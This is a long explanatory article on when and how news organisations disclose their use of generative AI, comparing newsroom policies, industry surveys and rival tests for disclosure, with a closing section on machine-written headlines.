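# When AI use must be disclosed: personal thresholds and explicit rules

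## What it means to disclose AI use

Disclosing AI use means telling an audience that artificial intelligence helped make what they are reading, watching or hearing. The question can arise in any trade that publishes, but it is especially pressing in journalism, because readers rely on news outlets for accounts of events they did not see and have some interest in how those accounts were produced. Most of the debate concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, images or sound in response to a typed request. Reporters and editors use it for tasks ranging from fixing a comma to writing a whole article, and hardly anyone thinks they need to tell readers about a corrected comma.

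AI use is widespread among journalists. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a survey, conducted between August and November 2024, that asked a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists how often they worked with AI on each of 31 tasks. More than half (56%) used it for at least one task every week, and 16% had never used it for any of them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and fewer journalists now avoid them. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets for the public-relations company Cision's 2026 report, 21% said they used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*).

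### AI in the making of one story

A local reporter covering a city council's vote to close a library starts with budgets, minutes and years of earlier coverage. AI can pick out every passage about the library, which the reporter then checks against the original. Large newsrooms do the same on a bigger scale. The New York Times built a tool called Cheat Sheet that takes in sets of documents, photos or transcripts and lays out the findings in a spreadsheet, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Even a quick search now involves AI, and can go wrong. In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia University, recounts that she thought she remembered a technology journalist training a language model on their own blog. Google's AI search summary supported her memory, but Google's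 chatbot, Gemini, had no source when she asked for one, so she cut the claim.

The reporter records the meeting and a few interviews, and software turns the recordings into text. Bauder (2026) writes in *More complex by the day* that transcription technology has largely ended the need to type up interviews by hand. Eileen O'Reilly, head of standards at the news site Axios, says in *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review, that she hopes AI will also transcribe and summarise council and school-board meetings that nobody has the staff to cover, so that reporters can see which ones deserve a phone call.

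Newsrooms disagree about whether AI may draft articles. Most of those with AI policies forbid staff to write articles with generative AI, CJR reports, and Zach Seward, who directs AI projects in the Times newsroom, calls the published article a "red line". But at the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, some reporters interview people and collect quotes, then give the material to AI, which writes the story, and a human edits it. Chris Quinn, the paper's editor, defends this as the best use of limited resources.

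Editing is less contentious. Axios's Axiomizer tool suggests sharper sentences and grammar fixes before a reporter hands in copy. O'Reilly's team would like it to check facts too, but in tests it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong.

An editor may ask AI for ten headline suggestions and pick one, or reject them all and write another. The Times allows its staff to brainstorm search-friendly headlines this way. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, does too. The AP's revised rules of July 2026 also permit AI for early research, translation, transcription, grammar and story summaries, provided that a journalist reviews all the output. Mistakes in summaries, the few lines or bullet points that stand in for an article, reach readers who don't read the article itself. Bloomberg had to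 issue several corrections to AI-generated summaries within a year.

The library story may then be translated. In 2024, AP began experimenting with AI translations of its English stories into Spanish, which a member of its Spanish-language staff edits before publication, according to Barrett in *Updates to generative AI standards*. The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, an investigative newsroom, uses AI to translate from Spanish to English, and the American Journalism Project's *How AI-assisted translation helps newsrooms reach new audiences* describes about three years of work there on improving the model's instructions. Finally, a synthetic voice can read the article aloud, or AI can turn the day's news into a podcast, as the Washington Post did in December 2025 despite complaints from its own journalists about errors.

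The British survey gives a rough idea of how common each use was in late 2024. It defined AI broadly enough to include older, rule-based automation.

| Task | UK journalists using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking or source assessment | 12% |
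| First drafts of articles | 10% |
| Still images | 6% |
| Audio | 4% |
| Video | 2% |

Much of this AI use is invisible to the reader. If AI found the right page of the minutes and the reporter then read it, the published sentence may be the same one the reporter would have written without AI. But with a headline, a translation or a synthetic voice, the reader may be reading or hearing the AI's output directly.

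### Where readers find out

A newsroom can disclose its use of AI on the item itself, in the byline or a note at the end, or on a policy page for the whole outlet.

A label is a line attached to one item, such as "Translated with AI" above the Spanish version of the library story. AP labeled its Spanish translations this way because, as Barrett explains, translation can change a story considerably. For AI summaries and headline suggestions, AP relied on a journalist's edit instead. Readers see a label when they need it, but it has room for only a few words, so they learn that AI was involved and seldom learn how. Someone also has to remember to attach it. The technology site Ars Technica had a policy of telling readers when it used AI, but failed to follow it on a story that included quotes fabricated by AI.

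Some outlets now credit AI in the byline. In December 2025, Business Insider began a trial of AI-generated stories, including politics briefs and lottery results, under the name "Business Insider AI News Desk". Readers can see from the byline that no reporter wrote the story, but not that human editors oversee it. This kind of byline also doesn't suit an article that a person wrote and AI only tidied. Business Insider had reason to take bylines seriously because, a few months earlier, it had removed two first-person essays by a "Margaux Blanchard" that appeared to be AI-generated and whose author it could not verify.

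An end note has more room to explain what the AI tool did and who checked the result, but only people who finish the article will read it. *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes an AP story that drew on more than 100 podcast appearances by Kash Patel, whom President Trump chose to run the FBI. The byline named the three reporters, and a note at the end named the product manager who had built the AI research tool.

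A policy page covers everything the outlet publishes. The NW Labor Press, a labour-movement newspaper in the American Northwest, published one on 24 November 2026. McIntosh (2026), in *How the Labor Press does*, frames it around accuracy and transparency. OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* collects examples of what such pages contain. Most list permitted uses, such as transcription or translation, and forbidden ones, such as manipulated images. MIT Technology Review promises that its writers do not use generative AI to draft any part of an article. A reader of the library story can learn from such a page how AI may have been used, but not which of those uses occurred in that story.

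Outlets can combine these. Navaroli suggests putting small icons on each article, one for each type of AI use, that link to a detailed policy page.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted

Most policies rely on a distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated text. Text is AI-assisted if a person composed it and used AI for part of the work, and AI-generated if a machine composed it, even if a person edited the result. Navaroli's columns are AI-assisted because she writes them herself and asks ChatGPT for synonyms. Business Insider's lottery briefs are AI-generated. The Plain Dealer's machine drafts are too, because software determined the words and their order, although a reporter did the interviews and an editor went over the copy.

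Whether a text counts as AI-written or AI-assisted can affect whether a newspaper will publish it. In 2026 the financier Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and acknowledged using AI when a reporter called to ask. The trade site Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American newspapers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that none of the editors who responded would accept an AI-written op-ed, though they treat AI assistance as a separate matter.

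AI-assisted writing can gradually become AI-generated writing. Suppose the reporter wrote every word of the library story, then had software correct the spelling. The software next shortens two wordy sentences, and the reporter accepts both changes. The reporter asks for a livelier opening paragraph and uses half of it, then asks for a better running order and uses all of it. The reporter then pastes in notes for a missing passage on the budget, gets back 150 words and keeps most of them. After another hour of this, a machine may have composed more than half the article, and nobody could identify the change that made it "generated" rather than "assisted".

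Experts who met in Brussels in October 2024 at the invitation of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research centre, ran into the same difficulty. Several of them proposed a graded scale like Nutri-Score, the label that rates foods in parts of Europe, with wholly human work at one end and wholly machine-made work at the other. CNTI's *If, When and How to Communicate Journalistic Uses of AI* also notes that the public would have to learn the grades and that the scoring would need constant updating. One participant, Verena Krawarik of the Austrian news agency APA, had worked with colleagues on a finer scale for use within the industry, which assigns more than 35 applications to six levels of automation. Japan's Asahi Shimbun uses three categories (support, organising and generation) in guidelines dated 1 November 2026 and promises to tell readers when generation plays a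 large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). Finer categories help, but someone still has to judge what counts as "a large part".

Whether work is AI-assisted or AI-generated also depends on what one is measuring. If a person writes 800 words on the library and AI writes the eight-word headline, the article is AI-assisted and the headline is AI-generated. A translation is harder to classify. The reporter did all the reporting and wrote the original, but AI wrote every sentence the Spanish-speaking reader sees, except for the editor's changes.

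Anyone who drafts a disclosure duty has to decide where on this continuum it begins, using either a bright-line rule or a standard. A bright-line rule fixes its conditions in advance, as when a parent tells a teenager to be home by ten. A standard is a general test that someone has to apply to each case, such as "don't stay out too late". The rule is easy to check but a bit arbitrary, while people can disagree about whether someone has met the standard. A newsroom that labels every item containing a machine-composed sentence follows a bright-line rule. Bloomberg News uses a standard, requiring its journalists to label AI when they use it "in a significant way".

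### From earnings reports to AI policies

Newsrooms were publishing machine-written articles well before ChatGPT. In 2014 AP began using an automated system to write up companies' quarterly earnings, and by January 2015 it was publishing 3,000 of these stories a quarter without a human byline (The Verge, *AP's 'robot journalists' are writing their own stories now*). That generation of software worked from structured figures and could not have covered a council meeting. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write about almost any subject. In 2023 the technology site CNET faced a backlash over AI-written articles whose origin it had not disclosed (Popular Science, *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*). News organisations soon began adopting AI policies, and Wired was among the first. In August 2023 AP barred its staff from using generative AI to create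 publishable content (Bauder, 2023, *AP creates AI guidelines*). That month, most news companies allowed some AI use under human supervision, while many banned AI-written articles (Axios, 2023, *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI*). By September, *Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023) could compare the policies of 52 news organisations.

Newsrooms have been loosening and rewriting these rules ever since. AP moved from its near-total ban to limited experiments in 2024 and to the longer list of permitted uses in 2026. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its voluntary ethics code, which hangs on many American newsroom walls, for the first time in 12 years, and AI is the first reason its ethics committee gives, according to *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026).

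Almost no one has opposed transparency in principle. In a survey by Trusting News, a group that advises newsrooms, 94% of American news consumers wanted newsrooms to be open about their use of AI. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* reviewed 30 studies and found that newsrooms with AI policies prioritize transparency, human supervision and verification. But few of the policies turn those priorities into concrete instructions, and some permit "appropriate" uses without defining the word. There is less agreement about which uses readers should be told about. Krawarik would not disclose the use of a spell-checker but would label anything published without a final check by a human editor. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism think-tank, believes that requiring newsrooms to disclose every use of AI in newsgathering would sometimes do readers a disservice. Navaroli,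 who wants "radical" transparency, has told her readers that she once asked ChatGPT for another word for "cringe".

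## Where practitioners draw the line

If the reporter on the library story had software correct the spelling, transcribe the interviews and cut the draft from 900 words to 600, Navaroli would tell readers about all of it. Richard Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, would not mention the spelling corrections, or the cuts if they were only for space.

Practitioners disagree partly because they ask different questions. They might ask whether AI played any part, who composed the words, whether AI changed the substance, whether readers would be surprised to learn that AI was used, or whether a person checked the result before publication. Any of these can be used to decide what to disclose, and different questions often lead to different conclusions about the same piece of work.

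### Any use

Navaroli comes closest to disclosing everything. Besides the synonyms and the failed Google search, she tells readers that she acts on most of the spelling and grammar flags in Google Docs. She also says that its autocomplete, which she has not managed to turn off, reminded her how to spell "chagrin". She even discloses that she asked ChatGPT for a LinkedIn post promoting an earlier column, though she disliked the result and used none of it.

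She goes this far partly because she thinks openness keeps journalists honest, spares them embarrassing admissions later, and lets readers see where information came from. She also objects to AI itself, because she regards its creation as a theft of intellectual property and worries about the climate and jobs. She thinks disclosure is the best way for people who don't abstain from AI to mitigate these problems. If the objection is to how companies built AI, taking a synonym from it raises the same concern as taking a paragraph. Readers who don't share that objection learn much less from a disclosure about the synonym.

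Navaroli suggests disclosing the reason for using the tool, the product's name, the prompts and what happened to the output. That takes a lot of text for an article that used AI six times. Leora Tanenbaum's *AI disclosure statement* instead covers her whole website with one short list of uses, from transcribing interviews to finding synonyms.

Mahadevan told Bauder that he objects to a blanket duty to disclose because AI now has too many uses between the first phone call and publication. He didn't explain why declaring them all would be a disservice to readers, but one problem is that if nearly every article carries the same notice, it no longer helps readers tell a machine-written story from one whose reporter used AI to search the council minutes.

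The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) makes a related argument about publishers that ask authors how they used AI. These publishers assume that AI use is a separate event an author can point to, when everyday research tools increasingly have it built in. They also assume that all uses are equally relevant, although help with prose carries different risks from help with data analysis. The first assumption is the harder problem for Navaroli, who could report the autocomplete only because she noticed it. A less attentive writer who sincerely promised to disclose everything would leave things out.

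### Who composed the words

Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, does not object to machine-written journalism as long as readers know about it. He would name the machine in the byline, as in "By chatGPT", or "By Susie Smith and Claude" if a person and Anthropic's model shared the work, with the names reversed if Claude did most of it. He would apply the same rule to automated earnings reports and sports stories, and to human ghostwriters.

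Tofel would disclose substantive editing by AI but not copy editing. He admits that the two overlap, though he thinks most journalists can say which one they have done. A writer need not disclose that AI condensed a piece to fit the space, unless the condensing changed what the piece conveys.

A disclosure test based only on who composed the text would miss some important help. Tofel has never used AI to write, but he uses it for research. When he was writing about presidential succession, AI helped him establish in a couple of minutes that the presidents pro tempore of the Senate, who are third in line, had been elderly for all but eight of the past 45 years. He used that fact to argue for changing the law. Because he wrote the sentences himself, a composition test would not require him to disclose AI's help.

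Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, describes a more troubling case, in which a writer asks a language model for an argument and then writes every sentence themselves. Turner argues that no AI detector could discover this, but the case is a problem for the composition test even if everyone is honest. Under that test, the writer who took the whole argument from AI has nothing to disclose, while a reporter who gathered every fact and had AI turn the notes into a routine news story has to share the byline.

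Bret Stephens (2026), a New York Times columnist, takes the strictest view of composition. In *I'm Begging You*, he pleads with people never to write with AI, and denies that editing a machine's first draft makes it one's own. Brewster (2026), in *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, instead proposes that authors rate their own work on a six-step scale and print the rating with the byline. H5 is work without any AI (spell-check doesn't count), H4 is AI help with everything except the writing, H3 is a full human draft that AI partly rewrote, H2 is a real back-and-forth between author and AI, H1 is a first draft that AI wrote from the author's own notes or interviews, and H0, "A.I. Slop", is text that AI wrote from a prompt alone.

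The Plain Dealer's stories would be H1. The scale gives readers much more information than a yes-or-no label, but it relies on authors grading themselves, and few will grade their own work as slop. Self-grades can also differ widely from other measures. Druckenmiller said he had rejected many of the chatbot's suggestions and that it hadn't written his whole op-ed, while Pangram, an AI detector, scored the piece as 100% AI.

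Some journalists think it does harm to measure how much of a text AI wrote. In *KI-skam kan gjøre journalistikken mindre åpen* ("AI shame can make journalism less open"), Vold (2026) and fellow Norwegian media professionals argue that journalists must be free to have AI write and rework text, including whole paragraphs. They predict that judging a journalist's independence by the number of AI-generated words will produce more shame and less openness. Brewster expects the opposite, because no one can expose a writer who has already disclosed using AI. Vold's prediction looks more plausible if readers and colleagues punish disclosure.

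### Whether AI changed the substance

Turner's case suggests asking whether AI shaped the content, rather than whether it wrote the sentences. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) requires authors to disclose any use of generative AI that "significantly affected the substance, originality, or reliability" of a submission. The editors don't expect authors to disclose using it for minor copy editing, broad background research or finding sources. An author who got the central argument from a chatbot would have to disclose that, even after writing every word by hand.

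Several newsrooms base disclosure on how much AI contributed. *AI transparency in journalism* (Schell, 2024), a Reuters Institute fellowship paper, examined when 13 AI policies required disclosure. The German magazine Der Spiegel required it when AI played "a significant role", and the Swedish daily Aftonbladet when AI had a considerable impact on the journalism. Other outlets looked at the degree of automation. The public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk labelled "largely automated" content, while the German news agency dpa labelled only content generated entirely by AI. ANP, the Dutch news agency, left the decision to its editors.

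A Plain Dealer story, with a reporter's interviews and an editor's changes, would probably need a label at Der Spiegel but not at dpa. Even outlets with similar wording may apply it differently, because "significant" is open to interpretation. An industry paper by Nordic publishers recommends disclosure for "significant journalistic impact" and leaves each publisher to interpret the phrase. In *Labeling AI-Generated News Content*, Zier and Diakopoulos (2024) see such flexibility as good, since news organisations have different goals and readers.

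Tofel's rule for condensing shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change affects substance. If the reporter on the library story asks AI to cut 300 words just to save space, the software might drop the only quote from a councillor who voted against the closure. The article would then convey something different, even though the reporter only meant to shorten it. Every cut removes some content, so a writer who relies on this exemption has to compare the two versions and decide whether what was lost mattered.

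The person judging whether AI has changed the substance of a piece may not be good at it. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, interviewed journalists who had used AI to build "party selection quizzes" for Norway's 2025 election, in which voters answer questions and learn which parties they agree with. At the broadcaster TV2, a student intern did this. She described AI as a complicated search engine and was convinced it had not influenced the result, so she would sincerely have said that it hadn't changed the substance. But she also said that four or five errors had got into the quiz because she hadn't checked things properly. One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of the wealth tax use in their arguments. She didn't recognise it as loaded, and removed it only after an economics journalist pointed it out.

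### Whether readers would be surprised

Brewster argues that readers care less about a writer's use of AI than about being misled. Voters don't resent a president for having a speechwriter, because everyone knows presidents have them. This suggests that writers should disclose whatever readers would not expect. That test explains why readers don't want a notice about spell-check, and it bases disclosure on a harm they would recognise, which is being misled.

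It also makes it easy for newsrooms to avoid disclosure. The person in charge of AI at Dagbladet, a Norwegian tabloid, told Reisjå and Løvlie that the paper had stopped labelling AI-assisted stories partly because readers probably expect AI in most cases. But a reader can expect newsrooms to use AI without knowing that it wrote a particular article. A presidential speech is different because the audience can assume every time that a speechwriter was involved.

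If general expectations were enough to satisfy the test, it would soon require almost no disclosure. Schell cites a 2024 survey in six countries by Fletcher and Nielsen, in which much of the public believed that journalists were already using generative AI for proofreading, headlines and article text. People that cynical would not be surprised by its use. And the more AI a newsroom used without telling anyone, the more its readers would come to expect it, and the less it would have to disclose.

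Readers don't have much to base their expectations on, either. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that across nine countries, an average of 24% of people said they had seen a label in the past week noting that content was made with AI. Editors also have little evidence of what readers expect. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) points out that current labels follow journalists' own ideas of responsible disclosure, and that researchers have done little work on how readers perceive them.

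### Whether a person checked the result

Krawarik's rule is to label anything that goes out without a final human check, a test that depends on the newsroom rather than the reader. An editor may not know how much of a text AI composed, but usually knows whether anyone read it. Unchecked text is also more likely to contain errors. Mahadevan, though he doubts blanket disclosure, thinks it fair for policies to require human involvement such as editing. Guidelines at all four newsrooms that Reisjå and Løvlie studied required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and staff to mark any exceptions clearly. When the newspaper VG launched a chatbot that answered readers directly, it presented the bot as a "non-editorial service".

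Mahadevan also finds it hard to say whether a human is editing the answers an outlet's chatbot gives to readers' questions. Somebody may have tested the bot and approved its instructions without seeing any particular reply.

Even when a person reads the text, the check can be superficial. Dagbladet has what its AI manager called a "quotation story machine". A reporter enters a story from, for example, the Daily Mail, gets a draft within seconds, edits it lightly and posts it. Some reporters have produced three in an evening alongside their other work. These stories count as reviewed, as would a story whose reviewer relied on AI. Dagbladet's quiz maker knew that colleagues had checked his quiz, but not whether they had used AI to do it.

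A newsroom that applies only this test would not have to tell readers that a machine wrote most of its articles, as long as editors read them first. Someone who mainly wants accurate news may accept that, but Navaroli and Tofel would not.

### Schell's framework

Schell, the deputy editor-in-chief of APA, combines several of these considerations. She assumes from the start that editors thoroughly review AI content before publishing it, and that deepfakes always need a label. Her framework covers everything else, and works roughly as follows:

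1. Break the making of a story into tasks, and look at each task in which AI takes part.
2. Ask who makes the editorial decisions in that task. These include which story to cover, which sources and information to use or discard, what angle and tone to take, and when and where to publish.
3. Ask who is the author, meaning whether a person, a machine or both together produce the text.
4. Decide whether to disclose. The more of either power the machine has, the stronger the case for telling readers.
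5. Choose the form of disclosure.

It is useful to separate the second step from the third because each catches things the other would miss. In *My brain on AI*, the podcaster who writes as babblery gives Claude interview transcripts, asks it for good quotes without changing a word, and checks the results against the transcript. The composition test doesn't apply because AI composed nothing, but Claude did help make an editorial decision by choosing quotes.

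The reverse happened in 2020, when the Guardian ran an essay under the byline of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The model wrote the words, but staff prompted it, shortened several of its texts and combined them into one. Schell complains that the headline credited a robot with the entire article and ignored the work people had done.

For the last step, Schell lists four forms of disclosure. Direct labelling and general transparency correspond to the labels and policy pages that outlets already use. Indirect labelling is machine-readable data attached to the file, which remains when other outlets republish the story. Specific transparency is an account of how a particular article was made, which readers can open with a click. She would attach these accounts to all articles, including those made without AI, so that a notice about AI doesn't look like a confession. She concedes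 that this takes work to set up and relies on readers to click.

The framework is good at showing an editor what to think about but much less help with the decision itself. In her later summary, *Key AI concepts to grasp in a new hybrid journalism era*, Schell (2025) writes that disclosure may be warranted if AI decisions "significantly affect" editorial choices or authorship. That is close to the wording of the policies she had reviewed, and two editors could fill in her matrix identically and still disagree about what counts as significant. *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, from the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, likewise bases its guidance on the audience, the context, and the nature and degree of the AI use.

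### Five tasks, five tests

The table applies each test on its own to five common tasks. "Yes" means the newsroom should tell readers. The answers are for a reporter who checks the transcript against the recording and reads the condensed draft before filing it.

| Task | AI played any part | AI composed the words | AI changed the substance | Readers would be surprised | Nobody checked the result |
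|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Transcribing an interview | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Condensing one's own draft | Yes | Only if AI rewrote sentences | Depends on what it cut | Probably not | No |
| Composing an article from a reporter's notes, which an editor then edits | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Probably | No |
| Publishing a machine-written brief unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

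The approaches largely agree only on the unread brief. They nearly agree on spelling and transcription, where only Navaroli's calls for disclosure. But if transcription software writes "can" for "can't", reversing what a source said, and the reporter doesn't check the recording, the substance test and the review test both give a different answer.

Disclosure tests give different results for condensing because the word covers several kinds of work. Software can condense a draft by deleting whole sentences, which involves no composing but may remove something important, or by rewriting every sentence more tightly, which involves a good deal of composing but may not change the meaning. Tofel would have the writer disclose condensing only if it changed the meaning. On Brewster's scale, a draft that AI had tightened would drop two grades from fully human work, to H3, whether or not the meaning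 changed.

Articles that software composes from a reporter's notes are the hardest case, and the most important, since newsrooms are already publishing them. Tofel would want disclosure because a machine wrote the article, while anyone who cares only about review would not, because a person checked it. The substance test gives no clear answer, because all the facts came from the reporter but the software chose which to put first and how much space to give each one. Schell would count those choices as editorial decisions, and an editor working from the finished copy may not realise that the story could have been told another way.

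### The argument from spell-check

People who doubt that AI use needs disclosing often compare it to software that nobody discloses. In *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, a discussion among editors at the Association for Psychological Science, Arturo Hernandez, who edits a psychology journal, says that AI is a new label for something old and that the autocomplete on our screens is a product of AI. Tofel notes that Microsoft Word has long flagged certain sentence structures, and asks how following its suggestions differs from letting AI condense one's work. VG's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that the newspaper doesn't announce its use of Excel.

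Taken to its extreme, the argument applies to every step in the library story, from corrected spelling to a mostly machine-written article. Nobody discloses spell-check, and each later step differs only slightly from the one before. If no single step is large enough to create a duty to disclose, even the final article needs no disclosure.

The argument works just as well backwards. Most people would want to know if an article was written entirely by AI. If we then reduce the AI's contribution a little at a time, the same reasoning implies that the duty to disclose never disappears, and writers must disclose even spell-check. An argument that supports both conclusions can't establish either. The philosophical puzzle of the heap has the same pattern. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but a single grain is not a heap.

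The argument is right that wherever a newsroom draws its line, two almost identical pieces of work will end up on opposite sides of it. This is also true of speed limits and voting ages, and it is tolerable if the cases near the line don't matter much. The comparison with spell-check is also a fair reply to anyone who thinks any use of AI must be disclosed.

But the two ends do differ, and Brewster's answer to Druckenmiller helps to show how. Druckenmiller said he writes with AI for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths. Brewster replied that maths has one right answer and writing doesn't. Spelling is like maths in this respect. A writer trying to spell "chagrin" is aiming for the one correct spelling, so it makes no difference who supplies a missing letter. An article about a library can open in countless acceptable ways, and readers will normally assume that the reporter chose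 the one they see.

Further along the slope, the software makes more of the choices that readers credit to the writer. This gives a newsroom a reason to treat the two ends differently, though it doesn't set a sharp boundary. It also explains why condensing is hard to place. Asking for 300 fewer words sounds as mechanical as a spell-check, but the software has to choose which words to cut.

### How journalists decide in practice

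Individual writers who explain their disclosure choices rarely apply a single test. Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, told CJR readers that he wrote his article himself and that Gemini and ChatGPT had critiqued earlier drafts. Under several of the tests, he would not have had to disclose this. Babblery's author took a headline from Claude and saw no need to mention it at the time, especially because the words came from her own piece. Turner dislikes mandatory disclosure but requires it from students.

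Between January and November 2025, Reisjå and Løvlie conducted 13 interviews with nine managers and journalists at Norway's two main public broadcasters, NRK and TV2, and its two largest tabloids, VG and Dagbladet. At first, all four had policies requiring clear labels on content made with help from generative AI. Labelling then became less clear and less consistent. Dagbladet dropped its labels because, its AI manager explained, AI was now part of so many stages of writing. VG replaced its rule about labelling AI-generated content with a vaguer promise to give understandable information about how it uses AI in its journalism. By the election, both papers had settled for a link at the bottom of every article to a general page about AI.

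The slope from spell-check seems to describe what happened here. A duty to disclose any use of AI in making content became impractical once AI was used for most things. The managers could have kept labels for only the quotation stories, but Dagbladet removed the label altogether. There may have been other motives. Early in the year, NRK's manager said that readers tended to become sceptical once they learned that AI had been used, and that he wasn't sure how to deal with it.

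None of the four election quizzes carried an AI label. VG used at least one question exactly as ChatGPT had phrased it, and Dagbladet used AI to help place the parties on the scale that determined voters' matches. VG's use would call for disclosure under the composition test, and Dagbladet's under the substance test. People completed the NRK quiz 2.9 million times and the VG quiz 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

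The journalists who made the quizzes disagreed about whether they should have disclosed using AI. Dagbladet's journalist compared it to searching Google or phoning people, which nobody announces. When the interviewers asked whether AI had affected the result, he said he didn't know. TV2's intern thought she could have been more open, and suspected that people lose trust when they can no longer tell what is AI and what isn't. Four newsrooms in a country with unusually high trust in the news can't represent the whole profession, and Reisjå was on study leave from NRK. Still, these were experienced organisations with written guidelines and staff training, and two people who had used AI for much the same job disagreed about disclosing it.

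## Machine-written headlines

Some newsrooms with strict rules against AI writing make an exception for headlines. CityBeat, an alternative newspaper in Cincinnati, promises that it doesn't publish AI-generated text and that people write its stories "in their totality". It also tells readers, "We may use AI to suggest headlines." If an editor uses a suggestion unchanged, the most prominent text on the page is AI-generated.

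How much it matters that a machine wrote a headline depends on how the headline reached the reader. Usually an editor chooses from a list of AI suggestions. A newsroom could also let software publish headlines that nobody there has read. Sometimes a platform such as Apple or Google writes its own headline for a publisher's article without asking.

### How newsrooms use the tools

Once the reporter has finished the library story, an editor pastes it into a chatbot, or presses a button in the publishing system, to request ten headlines of no more than 60 characters. The model drafts them from the article, typically varying the wording and which fact comes first. The editor then checks the chosen headline against the story.

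One article often needs several headlines. The one on the page may differ from the one in search results, which has to contain the words people type into Google, and a phone alert has to be shorter. Articles also have hidden text that describes their content for search engines, and the NW Labor Press sometimes has AI suggest this text.

In *Should AI Write My Headline?* (2026), Navaroli says she always thought headlines could be the one solid use for chatbots, since the models have been trained on practically every headline ever published. But she worries about journalists having to give the chatbot their draft. Stanford researchers who studied six AI developers in 2025 found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Navaroli therefore recommends that newsrooms forbid pasting unpublished drafts into public chatbots. A model running on the newsroom's own computers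 would be safer, but few newsrooms have one. Telling readers that AI wrote the headline does not reduce this risk to the newsroom and its sources.

After an editor approves two or three versions of a headline, software can show each one to a different group of readers, count the clicks, and then show everyone the most successful version. Newsrooms did this before generative AI, which mainly makes extra versions easier to produce. T.J. Thomson and fellow researchers write in Poynter that some outlets now have AI tools that predict from a draft headline how many subscriptions the story could bring in. They argue that this encourages journalists to present the news in more emotional and polarising ways. A "headline written with AI" label would not address this problem, because the pressure is the same if the journalist types every word.

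### Why headlines seem exempt

At most newspapers, copy editors usually wrote the headlines, and a reporter might first see the headline in the printed paper. A reader who knows this has no reason to think the person in the byline wrote the headline, so a machine-written one takes no credit away from the reporter. Tofel's remedy for machine-written articles is to name the machine in the byline, but this has no obvious equivalent for headlines, which have never had bylines.

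These two points are a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine headline deceives readers about who wrote it. But readers knew which newspaper was responsible for an anonymous headline and could blame the newspaper if the headline was wrong.

The third reason, that an editor approves the headline, deals with this directly. Wired relied on it in its 2023 AI rules. Its staff already came up with many headline ideas and an editor chose among them, so Wired said that getting ideas from AI "won't change this process substantively" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for*, 2023). European law also gives weight to an editor's review. The audience members Thomson's team interviewed seem to agree, since they were generally comfortable with AI for brainstorming and many expected a person to check AI content before publication.

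The strength of this reason depends on how the editor checks the headlines. An editor who reads only the ten suggestions can spot a clumsy phrase, but needs to know the article to spot a false headline. All ten will sound like headlines, so it is easy to choose the liveliest without checking it against the article.

### Why they may not be

People read only the headline of most news stories they come across. Thomson's interviewees were less comfortable with AI creating material the public sees than with AI working behind the scenes, but a headline that AI suggests behind the scenes can be published with a single click.

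A headline is also a factual claim, with very little room for qualifications. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A headline that shortened this to "Netanyahu arrested" would be false.

Errors in headlines can also reach readers without the article. Someone who sees a false headline on a phone's lock screen has no story to compare it with, as a reader of the full article would, and may never see the correction.

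Machine-written headlines mainly need careful checking. A label doesn't make a false headline true, and in experiments people have tended to believe true headlines less when told that AI wrote them. But while using AI to correct a comma is too minor to need disclosure, using it to write a headline is not, because choosing among dozens of acceptable headlines means deciding what most readers will learn.

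### What newsroom policies say

Wired's 2023 policy ruled out publishing AI-generated text, even a few sentences of background on how a gene-editing technique works. The magazine said it would treat a writer who used such text without disclosure much like a plagiarist. It allowed AI to suggest headlines and social media posts, but said "an editor has to approve the final choices for accuracy". Gideon Lichfield, then Wired's global editorial director, told Nieman Lab that the staff had debated whether AI should write headlines. Christina Veiga of the News Literacy Project, writing for Poynter (2023), praised Wired for explaining its rules to readers.

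Other outlets have adopted similar rules. The NW Labor Press never uses AI to write articles. It considers chatbots good at "the most formulaic parts of journalism like headline-writing" and sometimes takes their suggestions, but promises that "there is always human decision-making in whether and how those suggestions are implemented". AP's 2024 guidance, announced by Barrett, allowed an AI model to suggest headlines for some stories, to be "reviewed by an editor and edited as necessary before publication".

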